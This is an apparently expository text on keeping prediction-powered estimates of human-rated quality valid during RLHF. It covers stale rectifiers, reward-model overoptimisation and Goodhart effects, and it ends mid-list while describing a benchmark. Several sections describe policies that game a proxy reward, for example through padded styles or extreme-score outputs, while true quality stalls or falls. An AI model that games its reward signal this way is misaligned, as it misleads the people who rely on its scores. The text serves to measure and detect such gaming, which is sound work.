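# Keeping estimates built from proxy scores and human labels valid while the model is being trained

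## The estimator, the training loop and the assumption that connects them

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method from 2023 for estimating an average when trustworthy measurements are expensive and rough substitutes are cheap. In language model evaluation, the trustworthy measurement is usually a person's rating of an output, and the substitute is a score from another model. An evaluator collects scores on thousands of outputs and human ratings on a few hundred, then uses the ratings to correct the average score. If the scores predict the ratings reasonably well, the resulting confidence interval is much narrower than one based on the ratings alone.

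The correction requires rated and unrated outputs to come from the same distribution. An evaluator testing a finished model can meet this condition by choosing at random which outputs go to the raters. The condition is harder to meet during training, because every training step changes the distribution of the model's outputs, so earlier ratings are of outputs from a different distribution than the current model's.

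### Training against a proxy

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and here the policy is the model being trained. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Checkpoint 0 is the policy before this training began.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard loop. The training system samples prompts from a dataset and the policy writes a completion for each. A reward model then gives each whole completion a single score, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring completions become more probable. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so that the optimiser maximises

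average reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure (in nats) of how far one distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small β leaves the optimiser freer to chase reward.

To build a reward model, people compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a model that predicts their preferences. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training method many others copied, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. During reinforcement learning, the reward model, rather than people, scores the outputs. Other pipelines use a language-model judge, which is a general model instructed to grade outputs.

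Either kind of score is a proxy. In this section, f is the proxy score of an output, Y is the human label (the rating the proxy is supposed to predict), and e = f − Y is the proxy error, which is positive when the proxy overrates the output. In Lambert's view, even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how useful the model is to its users. So although the average of f is expected to rise during training, because the optimiser is raising it, that rise doesn't show how much the average of Y has risen. The quantity to estimate is the average of Y at a given checkpoint.

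### The prediction-powered mean

Take N outputs with proxy scores only, and n outputs with both a score and a human label. The estimate is

mean of f over the N outputs − mean of e over the n labelled outputs

The second term is the rectifier. It measures how much the proxy overrates on average, and the subtraction removes that amount from the proxy's mean. If the two samples are independent, their variances add:

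variance = Var(f)/N + Var(e)/n

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

The prediction-powered mean improves on labels alone through the second fraction, Var(e)/n. An average of n human labels has variance Var(Y)/n, and the errors of a decent proxy vary much less from output to output than the labels do. The other fraction, Var(f)/N, is small because scores are easy to produce and N can be large.

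As a running example, suppose raters grade outputs between 0 and 1 and the proxy uses the same scale. At checkpoint 0 an evaluator has N = 10,000 scored outputs and n = 400 labelled ones. The standard deviation of both f and Y is 0.40, and that of e is 0.20. The mean proxy score is 0.62 and the true mean label is 0.60, so the proxy overrates by 0.02 on average. The variance is 0.16/10,000 + 0.04/400 = 0.000116, which gives a standard error of 0.0108 and an interval of about ±0.021 around an estimate that centres on 0.60. The 400 labels alone would give ±0.039, and reaching ±0.021 without the proxy would take nearly 1,400 labels. The raw proxy average has a narrower interval, 0.62 ± 0.008, but that interval excludes the true value.

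### Why a bad proxy does no harm, and what can

The estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is, although a poor proxy widens the interval. The mean of f over the scored outputs has expectation E[f], and the mean of e over the labelled outputs has expectation E[f] − E[Y]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels E[f] and leaves E[Y]. The argument requires only one thing of f, that it was fixed without using these labels. If the proxy scored every output 5, its error on each would be 5 − Y, and the estimate would equal the average of the human labels.

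*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of estimating a model's win rate, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. It uses three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with between 414 and 494 votes, and treats a random tenth of the votes as labelled. Two language-model judges supplied the proxy verdicts. In three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, 90% intervals built from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate across 1,000 random splits. Intervals from a tuned version of the prediction-powered estimator contained it close to 90% of the time in all six. Some of the judging was weak. On the pairing with Qwen3-235B, the share of human-voted wins recognised and the share of human-voted losses recognised summed to 1.14, where guessing gives 1.

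The labelled tenth in that experiment was drawn at random from the same votes as the rest, so the two samples shared a distribution. E[f] appears twice, once from each sample, and cancels only if both values are the same. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) assumes in its set-up that labelled and unlabelled inputs have identical distributions. Chen and colleagues describe the condition as labels "missing completely at random", meaning that whether an output gets a label has nothing to do with its quality or its score. They leave shifts between the two samples to future work.

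Other statistics papers describe the same limit. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that PPI needs at least some labels from the population under study. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing PPI estimators have no general, theoretically justified way to handle a difference between the labelled and unlabelled samples, and proposes estimators that can. The Python package for PPI, ppi_py, gives every labelled and unlabelled observation a weight of one unless the user supplies other weights, so a user who passes in labels from an old checkpoint and scores from a new one gets back an ordinary-looking estimate.

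### Tuning the weight on the proxy

The plain estimator has a weakness even when its assumption holds. If the proxy is noisy enough that Var(e) exceeds Var(Y), the correction adds more noise than the scores remove, and the evaluator would have done better with the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues fix this with a factor λ on the proxy terms:

mean of Y over the n labelled outputs + λ × (mean of f over the N outputs − mean of f over the n labelled outputs)

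At λ = 1 this is the original estimator, rearranged. At λ = 0 the proxy disappears and the labels' own average remains. With both samples from one distribution, the bracket has expectation zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and the evaluator can choose the value that minimises the variance:

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

In practice the evaluator estimates λ* from the data, as ppi_py does by default, and the resulting intervals are valid in large samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated proxies equal to the true label plus noise, at three noise levels. The tuned estimator behaved like λ = 1 with little noise and moved towards λ = 0 with heavy noise. At the intermediate level, it clearly outperformed both fixed settings.

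In the running example, the covariance of Y and f is 0.14, so λ* is about 0.84 and tuning shrinks the half-width from 0.021 to 0.020. Tuning is hardly worthwhile here because the proxy is good, but it is useful when nobody knows beforehand whether the proxy is good.

### Old labels on a new checkpoint

Training then continues to checkpoint 2. Scoring outputs is cheap, so the evaluator scores 10,000 new ones. Collecting another 400 human labels is expensive, so the evaluator might reuse the rectifier from checkpoint 0. The evaluator cannot see the true situation, which is as follows.

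| | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy score | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Mean human label | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Mean proxy error | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The policy has improved by 0.08, but the proxy's average has risen by 0.18 because training has also increased the share of outputs that the proxy overrates. With the old rectifier, the estimate for checkpoint 2 is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, while the true value is 0.68.

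The general formula takes one line. Write E₀ for an average over the outputs of checkpoint 0 and Eₜ for an average over those of a later checkpoint t. The estimate with stale labels has expectation

Eₜ[f] − E₀[e] = Eₜ[Y] + Eₜ[e] − E₀[e]

so that

bias = Eₜ[e] − E₀[e]

which is the mean proxy error now minus the mean proxy error then. A large error does no damage if it stays put: a proxy that overrated every checkpoint by 0.30 would leave the stale estimate unbiased. A proxy with no average error at all on the day of labelling can still mislead later.

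Keeping the prompts the same is not enough, because the joint distribution of prompts and outputs has to match. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes a change in the prompts from what it calls transport failure, in which a different policy gives different kinds of answers to the same prompts, such as longer ones, and the judge's bias depends on the kind of answer. If the proxy and the raters' standards stay fixed, the proxy's error on any particular output is the same at checkpoint 2 as at checkpoint 0. Only the frequencies of the outputs have changed, so likelihood ratios can sometimes make old labels usable by reweighting the old outputs to match the new frequencies.

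The reported interval does not reveal the problem, because its width depends on the spread of the errors among the old labels and the spread of the new scores. If both are unchanged, the evaluator reports 0.78 ± 0.021. Most of that width comes from the errors among the old labels; even if the new scores had no spread, the half-width would be 0.020. The estimate is 0.10 too high, about nine standard errors, so an interval built this way would almost never contain the true value.

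Collecting more labels from checkpoint 0 makes the problem worse, because they estimate E₀[e] more precisely and E₀[e] is the wrong number to subtract. With 1,600 of these labels the interval is 0.78 ± 0.013, and with 10,000 it is 0.78 ± 0.009. The interval narrows around the same centre, so the same error goes from nine standard errors to more than twenty.

Applying one fixed rectifier at every checkpoint does not correct comparisons between checkpoints, because it subtracts the same constant from every point on the learning curve. The "corrected" curve is the raw proxy curve moved down by 0.02, so it still shows the proxy's gain of 0.18 between the two checkpoints, while the true gain is 0.08. The noise in the shared rectifier cancels from the difference, so the evaluator can attach a tight interval, about ±0.011, to the wrong gain. Picking the best checkpoint from this curve is the same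 as picking it by proxy score.

### Can λ repair the bias?

For a general λ the bias from stale labels is

bias = λ × (Eₜ[f] − E₀[f]) − (Eₜ[Y] − E₀[Y])

or λ times the change in the proxy's mean, minus the change in human quality. In the example this is 0.18λ − 0.08.

| λ | Estimate for checkpoint 2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old labels alone) | 0.60 ± 0.039 | −0.08 |
| 0.44 | 0.68 ± 0.026 | 0 |
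| 0.84 (variance-minimising) | 0.75 ± 0.020 | +0.07 |
| 1 (original estimator) | 0.78 ± 0.021 | +0.10 |

At λ = 0, the bias is the change in human quality with its sign reversed, because the evaluator is reporting checkpoint 0's average as checkpoint 2's. Falling back to λ = 0 therefore protects PPI++ from a useless proxy but not from old labels. Some value of λ removes the bias, here 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, but finding it requires knowing the change in human quality, which is what the evaluator set out to measure. The usual tuning formula is based only on variance and gives a different value.

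The missing λ could be found by also assuming that the judge's error rates are the same from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies judges that return only right or wrong, and examines when labels on one model's answers can correct the judge's scores on another's. Let J be the share of correct answers the judge passes, plus the share of incorrect answers it fails, minus one. A perfect judge has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. If both shares are the same for the two models, the judge's average changes by J times the change in true accuracy, and λ = 1/J makes the estimate unbiased. With that choice, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests.

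Training against the proxy breaks this assumption. Since J cannot exceed 1, the average score from a judge with constant error rates cannot change by more than the quality it measures. A binary judge whose average rose by 0.18 while quality rose by 0.08 must therefore have changed its error rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then move the estimate in the wrong direction. With J = 0.8 at checkpoint 0, it would multiply the proxy's rise by 1.25 and put checkpoint 2 at about 0.83, further from the true quality of 0.68 than the uncorrected stale estimate.

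Fiedler's data show that sharing calibration labels between models can produce an estimate with the wrong sign and an interval that excludes zero. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the true accuracy of Gemma 3 12B is 0.048 higher than that of Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge and one shared set of calibration labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of that difference was −0.330, with a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the sign right, but its estimate of +0.149 was too high and its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler compared two unrelated models, whereas neighbouring checkpoints of one training run will usually be much more alike, so the size of the error does not carry over to them. However, neither model had been training against the judge, and such training could make the error larger.

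## Why training pushes outputs towards the proxy's largest errors

The bias of a stale rectifier is the change in the mean proxy error since labelling. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, and an output can score highly because it is good, because the proxy overrates it, or both. The change therefore tends to be positive, whereas it would be negative about as often as positive if training moved the policy in directions unrelated to the error. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

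### The rate at which the error grows

The training objective given earlier, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives every output the probability

new probability = old probability × exp(t·f) / Z

where t = 1/β and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Checkpoint 0 has t = 0, and a larger t means harder optimisation. Reinforcement learning on a real model only approximates the tilted policy, but the formula allows an exact calculation of which way the error moves.

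As t grows, the probability of each output changes at a relative rate of f − Eₜ[f]. Outputs that score above the current average for their prompt become more common, and the others become rarer. For any quantity g defined on outputs, it follows that

rate of change of Eₜ[g] = Eₜ[g × (f − Eₜ[f])] = Covₜ(g, f)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version for the whole move away from the starting policy. The average of g changes by the covariance of g with exp(t·f) under the starting policy, divided by Z. In the paper, g is agreement with a user's false belief, but the identity holds for any bounded quantity, including the proxy error.

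With g = f, the rate is Varₜ(f), so the average score cannot fall. With g = e, and since e = f − Y,

rate of change of Eₜ[e] = Varₜ(f) − Covₜ(Y, f) = Varₜ(f) × (1 − slope)

The slope, Covₜ(Y, f) / Varₜ(f), is the coefficient from regressing human labels on proxy scores among outputs to the same prompt. At any moment, then, for each point the proxy score gains, human quality rises by the slope and the error rises by 1 − slope.

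| Slope of Y on f | Human quality | Mean proxy error | Estimate with stale labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Rises faster than the proxy | Falls | Too low |
| Exactly 1 | Rises with the proxy | Constant | Unbiased |
| Between 0 and 1 | Rises more slowly | Rises | Too high |
| Below 0 | Falls | Rises faster than the proxy | Too high, and wrong about the direction |

The slope is usually below 1. It equals the correlation between labels and scores times the ratio of their standard deviations, so it equals the correlation when the standard deviations are the same. In the running example, the slope is 0.14/0.16 = 0.875. If this slope holds within each prompt, the proxy's gain of 0.18 between checkpoints 0 and 2 adds, to first order, (1 − 0.875) × 0.18 = 0.0225 to the mean error.

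A bias of 0.0225 would be harmless for the model's users, since seven eighths of the gain is real, but it already makes the evaluator's confidence interval unreliable. The stale estimate has a standard error of 0.0108, so the bias is about two standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 45% of the time.

Tuning λ happens to remove most of this part of the bias. When scores greatly outnumber labels, the variance-minimising λ nearly equals the slope of Y on f, and a λ equal to the slope cancels the bias from a rise in quality equal to the slope times the proxy gain. But in the running example, tuning only reduced the bias from 0.10 to 0.07. The true error rose by 0.10, more than four times what the slope predicts, so something else must have caused the rest of the rise.

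### What tilting leaves unchanged

When two outputs to the same prompt have the same score, tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so if one was three times as common as the other at checkpoint 0, it stays three times as common at every t. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same property. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on where its score ranks among outputs to that prompt.

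Either kind of selection therefore changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of outputs that receive it, so the average human label at a given prompt and score stays the same. If the proxy was calibrated per prompt, meaning that outputs scoring 0.9 on a prompt had an average human label of 0.9, it stays calibrated and its mean error stays at zero, however strong the selection.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a broader result in a simplified model. If the proxy is the exact Bayesian estimate of quality given the preference data, then any policy, tilted or not, that chooses outputs using only that data has an average true reward equal to its average proxy reward. But a neural reward model fitted to comparisons is not an exact Bayesian estimate, so the result describes an ideal case.

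The words "per prompt" matter because a proxy can be calibrated across all prompts without being calibrated within each one. Suppose the model always answers half the prompts correctly and always fails the other half. A proxy gives 0.75 to three quarters of the answers to the easy prompts and a quarter of the answers to the hard ones, and 0.25 to the rest. It is calibrated across all prompts, because 75% of the answers scoring 0.75 are correct, as are 25% of those scoring 0.25. Now suppose the optimiser changes the model's answers until they all score 0.75. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but accuracy stays at 0.50 because the prompts are the same and the model still fails the hard ones. An evaluator who labels one output per prompt can't detect this, because measuring how accuracy changes with score within a prompt requires labels on several outputs to that prompt.

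Preservation also limits what can explain the missing 0.0775 in the running example. If the mean label rises linearly with the score, with the same slope on every prompt, then the slope of 0.875 applies at every t and exact tilting adds only 0.0225 to the error. The larger rise must come from a nonlinear relationship between the score and the mean label, or from training that doesn't behave like tilting.

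### How real training departs from tilting

A neural network cannot adjust the probability of each output separately. An update that makes one high-scoring answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely, and over many updates the policy can reach kinds of output that checkpoint 0 almost never produced. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the optimised policy may start producing styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the feedback data, and the reward model must then extrapolate. The mixture of outputs that receive a given score therefore changes during training.

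Suppose the proxy overrates a padded style of answer by 0.50 more than it overrates other answers. If training increases that style to only about 15% of outputs, it accounts for nearly all of the missing 0.0775. If the style made up 0.5% of outputs at checkpoint 0, the evaluator's 400 labels would have included about two examples.

The KL divergence is a rough hint of how far a run has departed from tilting, because the tilted policy has the smallest KL of any policy with the same average score. If scores are roughly normal, tilting would produce the running example's gain at a KL of about 0.1 nats. A logged KL of several nats would mean that most of the change in the policy was something other than reweighting by score. The error may still not have grown, because changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the raters' labels also add KL.

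The other departure is in the high-score tail, and there even exact tilting is no protection, because calibration is only known where labels exist. With best-of-n at n = 1,000, the chosen output sits on average at about the top 0.1% for its prompt. A random sample of 400 labels contains, on average, less than one output from that region. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built a case of this kind from 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward everywhere except in a top slice of scores, where they reversed the relationship. Under best-of-n the true reward first rose and then fell. (What to do about outputs that no label covers is a later subject.)

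### The experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The standard measurements of this process come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of GPT-3-generation models. Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would have required far too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores gold. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

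The gold score rose, peaked and declined while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves, with a and b as constants that differ between the methods:

- best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then confirmed it on a run with n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

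These experiments measured the bias of a stale rectifier almost directly. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero on both the gold and the proxy scale. The gap between the two curves is therefore Eₜ[e] − E₀[e], which is the bias of a rectifier estimated under the starting policy.

Larger proxies and more comparison data reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a KL value from one method is a poor guide to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. In their runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping.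 It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Regression to the mean, and why it is not enough

The simplest explanation of the gap is what Gao and colleagues, following an earlier taxonomy, call regressional Goodhart. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Among outputs with a given score, the expected quality is then

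mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Selecting for high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise that raises the score, in proportion to their variances. Quality's share of the total variance is the slope from the covariance derivation. This slope lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change as the score rises, so each extra point of proxy score adds some quality on average, but less than a point, and the gap between score and quality widens steadily.

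The gold scores in the experiments fell, which cannot happen under this model. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the model's assumptions or something else is also happening. They expect the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves outputs outside the proxy's training distribution, where the relation between score and quality is weaker. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

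On this reading, the regressional part of the gap in the best-of-n formula grows in proportion to d, because proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d. The extremal part is b·d², which is proportional to the KL divergence. It starts smaller but eventually exceeds the regressional part, so an evaluator who finds a small error in a stale rectifier early in a run cannot assume that the error will keep growing at the same rate.

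Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's outputs and does not change the mix of outputs at each proxy score, so new kinds of output cannot explain the decline under best-of-n. The starting policy's highest-scoring outputs must already have been worse than those scoring slightly lower, and enough human labels at the very top of the score range would have shown this before any training. Under reinforcement learning, a decline can come either from this existing problem or from new kinds of output.

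### Later replications

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They also tested a version with a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer kind of proxy, a rubric of criteria that an output should meet. In its base run on medical prompts, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, where the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

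Aouad and colleagues repeated the original design in September 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. In their theory, the gain in quality is at most proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, the data can support no further gain in quality, and any further rise in the proxy is error. The limit moves slowly, because multiplying the comparisons by 500, as they did, increases √(log M) by only 40%. The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels), though for that proxy a plain log M fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-n and tilting but did not train a policy, so these results leave out the errors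 that come from new kinds of output.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the worst case, the error can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Scores are heavy-tailed when the probability of exceeding a level s shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of s.

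Suppose training raises the probability of outputs scoring above a very high level s to c/s. The average score goes up by at least about c, however large s is. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly c/s times the log of the factor by which the probability of those outputs rises. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than s, so the KL divergence approaches zero as s increases. For example, if the original probability of exceeding s is s⁻³, raising the share of outputs above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. With a normal distribution of the same spread, that gain would require 1.5 nats.

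If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can barely improve on its true quality, so nearly all of the gain in proxy score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. It also requires scores with no effective upper bound. On a scale from 0 to 1, as in the running example, the mean error cannot exceed 1, and a small KL allows only a small change in it.

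Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's scores on random token sequences. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. An adversarial search found high-scoring sequences, but they were so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and two models are a small sample.

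If the errors in ordinary reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain why gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds normal noise with variance 4 to the scores of outputs with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly right. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, because outputs good enough to earn that score without error are much rarer. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it returns to zero, the average for all outputs.

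This proxy is unbiased at every level of quality but badly miscalibrated at high scores. An evaluator who groups labelled outputs by human rating and finds no average error in any group would miss the problem. Grouping the outputs by proxy score would reveal it, given enough labels among the high-scoring outputs.

### When the error hardly grows

A large divergence is not inevitable. The simplest exception is the constant error mentioned earlier, which leaves a stale rectifier correct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy with the same error on every output also ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n cannot cause a systematic decline.

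The mean error also stays the same when the error is uncorrelated with the score. Suppose a proxy for coding answers checks only whether the program works, while raters also care about readability. If working programs are neither more nor less readable than broken ones, then Cov(e, f) is zero, and selecting for working programs does not change average readability. Training against the proxy therefore does not increase the mean error, even though the proxy misses much of what the raters value.

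Light-tailed error that is independent of true quality is a milder exception. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, weakening the KL penalty increases true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound. The proxy score still diverges somewhat from quality, because independent error always has a positive covariance with the score. If the proxy's errors in the running example were independent of quality, with the same standard deviation of 0.20, the slope would be 0.8 and a fifth of every proxy gain would be error.

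Dependence alone need not be harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study quality and error that are jointly normal and correlated. If quality varies more than the error does, it keeps rising with the proxy, in the ratio

(Var(Y) + Cov(Y, e)) / (Var(Y) + Var(e) + 2·Cov(Y, e))

which is the slope of Y on f again and equals 0.875 in the running example. With a heavy-tailed error whose largest values fall on the worst outputs, quality sinks to its minimum instead. An earlier analysis that assumed independence, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), also found only a very weak effect for normal errors, whereas errors that follow a power law could make the proxy negatively correlated with the goal.

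Results vary in both theory and experiment. Khalaf and colleagues show that under best-of-n the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each as the gold model for the other nine. Under best-of-n, the gold score showed almost no decline when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained on 15% flipped labels. Proxies with similar test-set accuracy led to quite different outcomes, so accuracy did not reliably predict whether the gold score would fall.

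Coste and colleagues largely eliminated the decline by changing the proxy. They trained five reward models and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, gold scores no longer fell, even at n = 12,500. With reinforcement learning, preventing the decline also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large and produced a noticeably worse policy.

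A gold score that never falls should reassure an evaluator less than it seems to. It shows that the gold score rose with the proxy score (a slope above zero), but a stale rectifier stays accurate only if the two rise by the same amount (a slope of one).

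## Checking whether old labels still describe the current checkpoint

Old labels contain no information about how much the mean proxy error has changed since raters produced them. Evaluators can estimate the change directly from a modest number of fresh labels, which are human labels on outputs of the checkpoint being evaluated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* introduces such a check, the transport test, which examines whether a correction learned on one policy is still right on average for another.

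### The procedure

1. Fix the old correction, the significance level and the number of fresh labels m before anyone sees a new label.
2. Draw m outputs at random from those of the current checkpoint, with the same prompts and sampling settings as in the evaluation itself.
3. Have raters label them under the original instructions, without showing them the proxy score or the checkpoint.
4. For each output, compute the residual: proxy score − old rectifier − human label.
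5. Divide the mean residual by its standard error, and reject the old correction if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The mean residual has expectation Eₜ[e] − E₀[e], so it estimates the bias itself. Its variance has two parts:

variance = Varₜ(e)/m + Var₀(e)/n

The second part is the uncertainty in the old rectifier, which was estimated from only n labels. In the running example, 100 fresh labels at checkpoint 2 would give a mean residual of around 0.10. If the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is √(0.04/100 + 0.04/400) = 0.022. The mean residual is then about 4.5 standard errors from zero, so the test rejects.

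### How many labels the test needs

Suppose first that the old rectifier is exact and that the true shift is δ. The test ratio is then centred on δ√m/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and it varies around that centre with a standard deviation of 1. For the ratio to exceed 1.96 in 80% of samples, its centre must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Solving for m gives

m = 7.84 σ²/δ²

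Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many labels. With σ = 0.20, the evaluator needs about 125 labels to detect a shift of 0.05 and 784 to detect one of 0.02.

Uncertainty in the old rectifier raises the number of fresh labels needed. Its standard error in the running example is 0.01, so detecting a shift of 0.05 with 80% power takes 183 labels instead of 125. Even with unlimited fresh labels, the test cannot detect a shift smaller than 2.80 × 0.01 = 0.028 with that power.

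*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends 50 to 200 labels per policy. If σ = 0.20 and the old correction is exact, the transport test can detect a shift of about 0.08 with 50 labels and about 0.04 with 200. Both shifts are large compared with the stale estimate's interval of ±0.021. The test therefore needs few labels to detect gross failures but many to detect small ones. Detecting a shift as large as the half-width that the old rectifier contributes to the interval takes about twice as many labels as the rectifier did, since (2.80/1.96)² is about 2.

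### Why a pass proves little

Suppose the error has grown by 0.05 and the evaluator labels 50 outputs. Even if the old rectifier were exact, the test would reject it only 42% of the time. The other 58% of the time, the evaluator would keep the old rectifier, although the stale estimate is off by more than four standard errors and its 95% interval would contain the true value less than 1% of the time. With fewer labels or noisier raters, the old rectifier would pass the test even more often.

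An equivalence test assumes that the old labels no longer describe the current checkpoint unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator chooses a margin δ in advance, the largest tolerable bias, and the null hypothesis is that the shift is at least δ in either direction. The old labels pass only if two one-sided tests, one against +δ and one against −δ, both reject. As *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the shift to lie entirely between −δ and +δ. With too few labels, the interval is too wide and the old labels fail the test.

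If the true shift is zero, the equivalence test has 80% power when m = (1.645 + 1.28)² σ²/δ², or about 8.56 σ²/δ². In the table, σ is 0.20.

| Shift to detect, or margin | Difference test, exact old rectifier | Difference test, rectifier from 400 labels | Equivalence test, exact old rectifier | Equivalence test, rectifier from 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 34 | 34 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 183 | 137 | 208 |
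| 0.02 | 784 | impossible | 856 | impossible |

Certification takes more labels when there is a real shift inside the margin. With a margin of 0.05, the evaluator needs about 275 labels if the true shift is 0.02, compared with about 137 if there is no shift.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes the same argument about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 claims it audited named a margin in advance. Its planning formula uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.28. The smaller constant is correct for a single one-sided test, but with two tests and no true difference it gives about 60% power, not the stated 80%. An evaluator who worries only about overrating, the usual direction of error during training, can run just the test against +δ and use 0.84, which reduces the number of labels needed from 137 to 99.

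### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tried the transport test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the base policy
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
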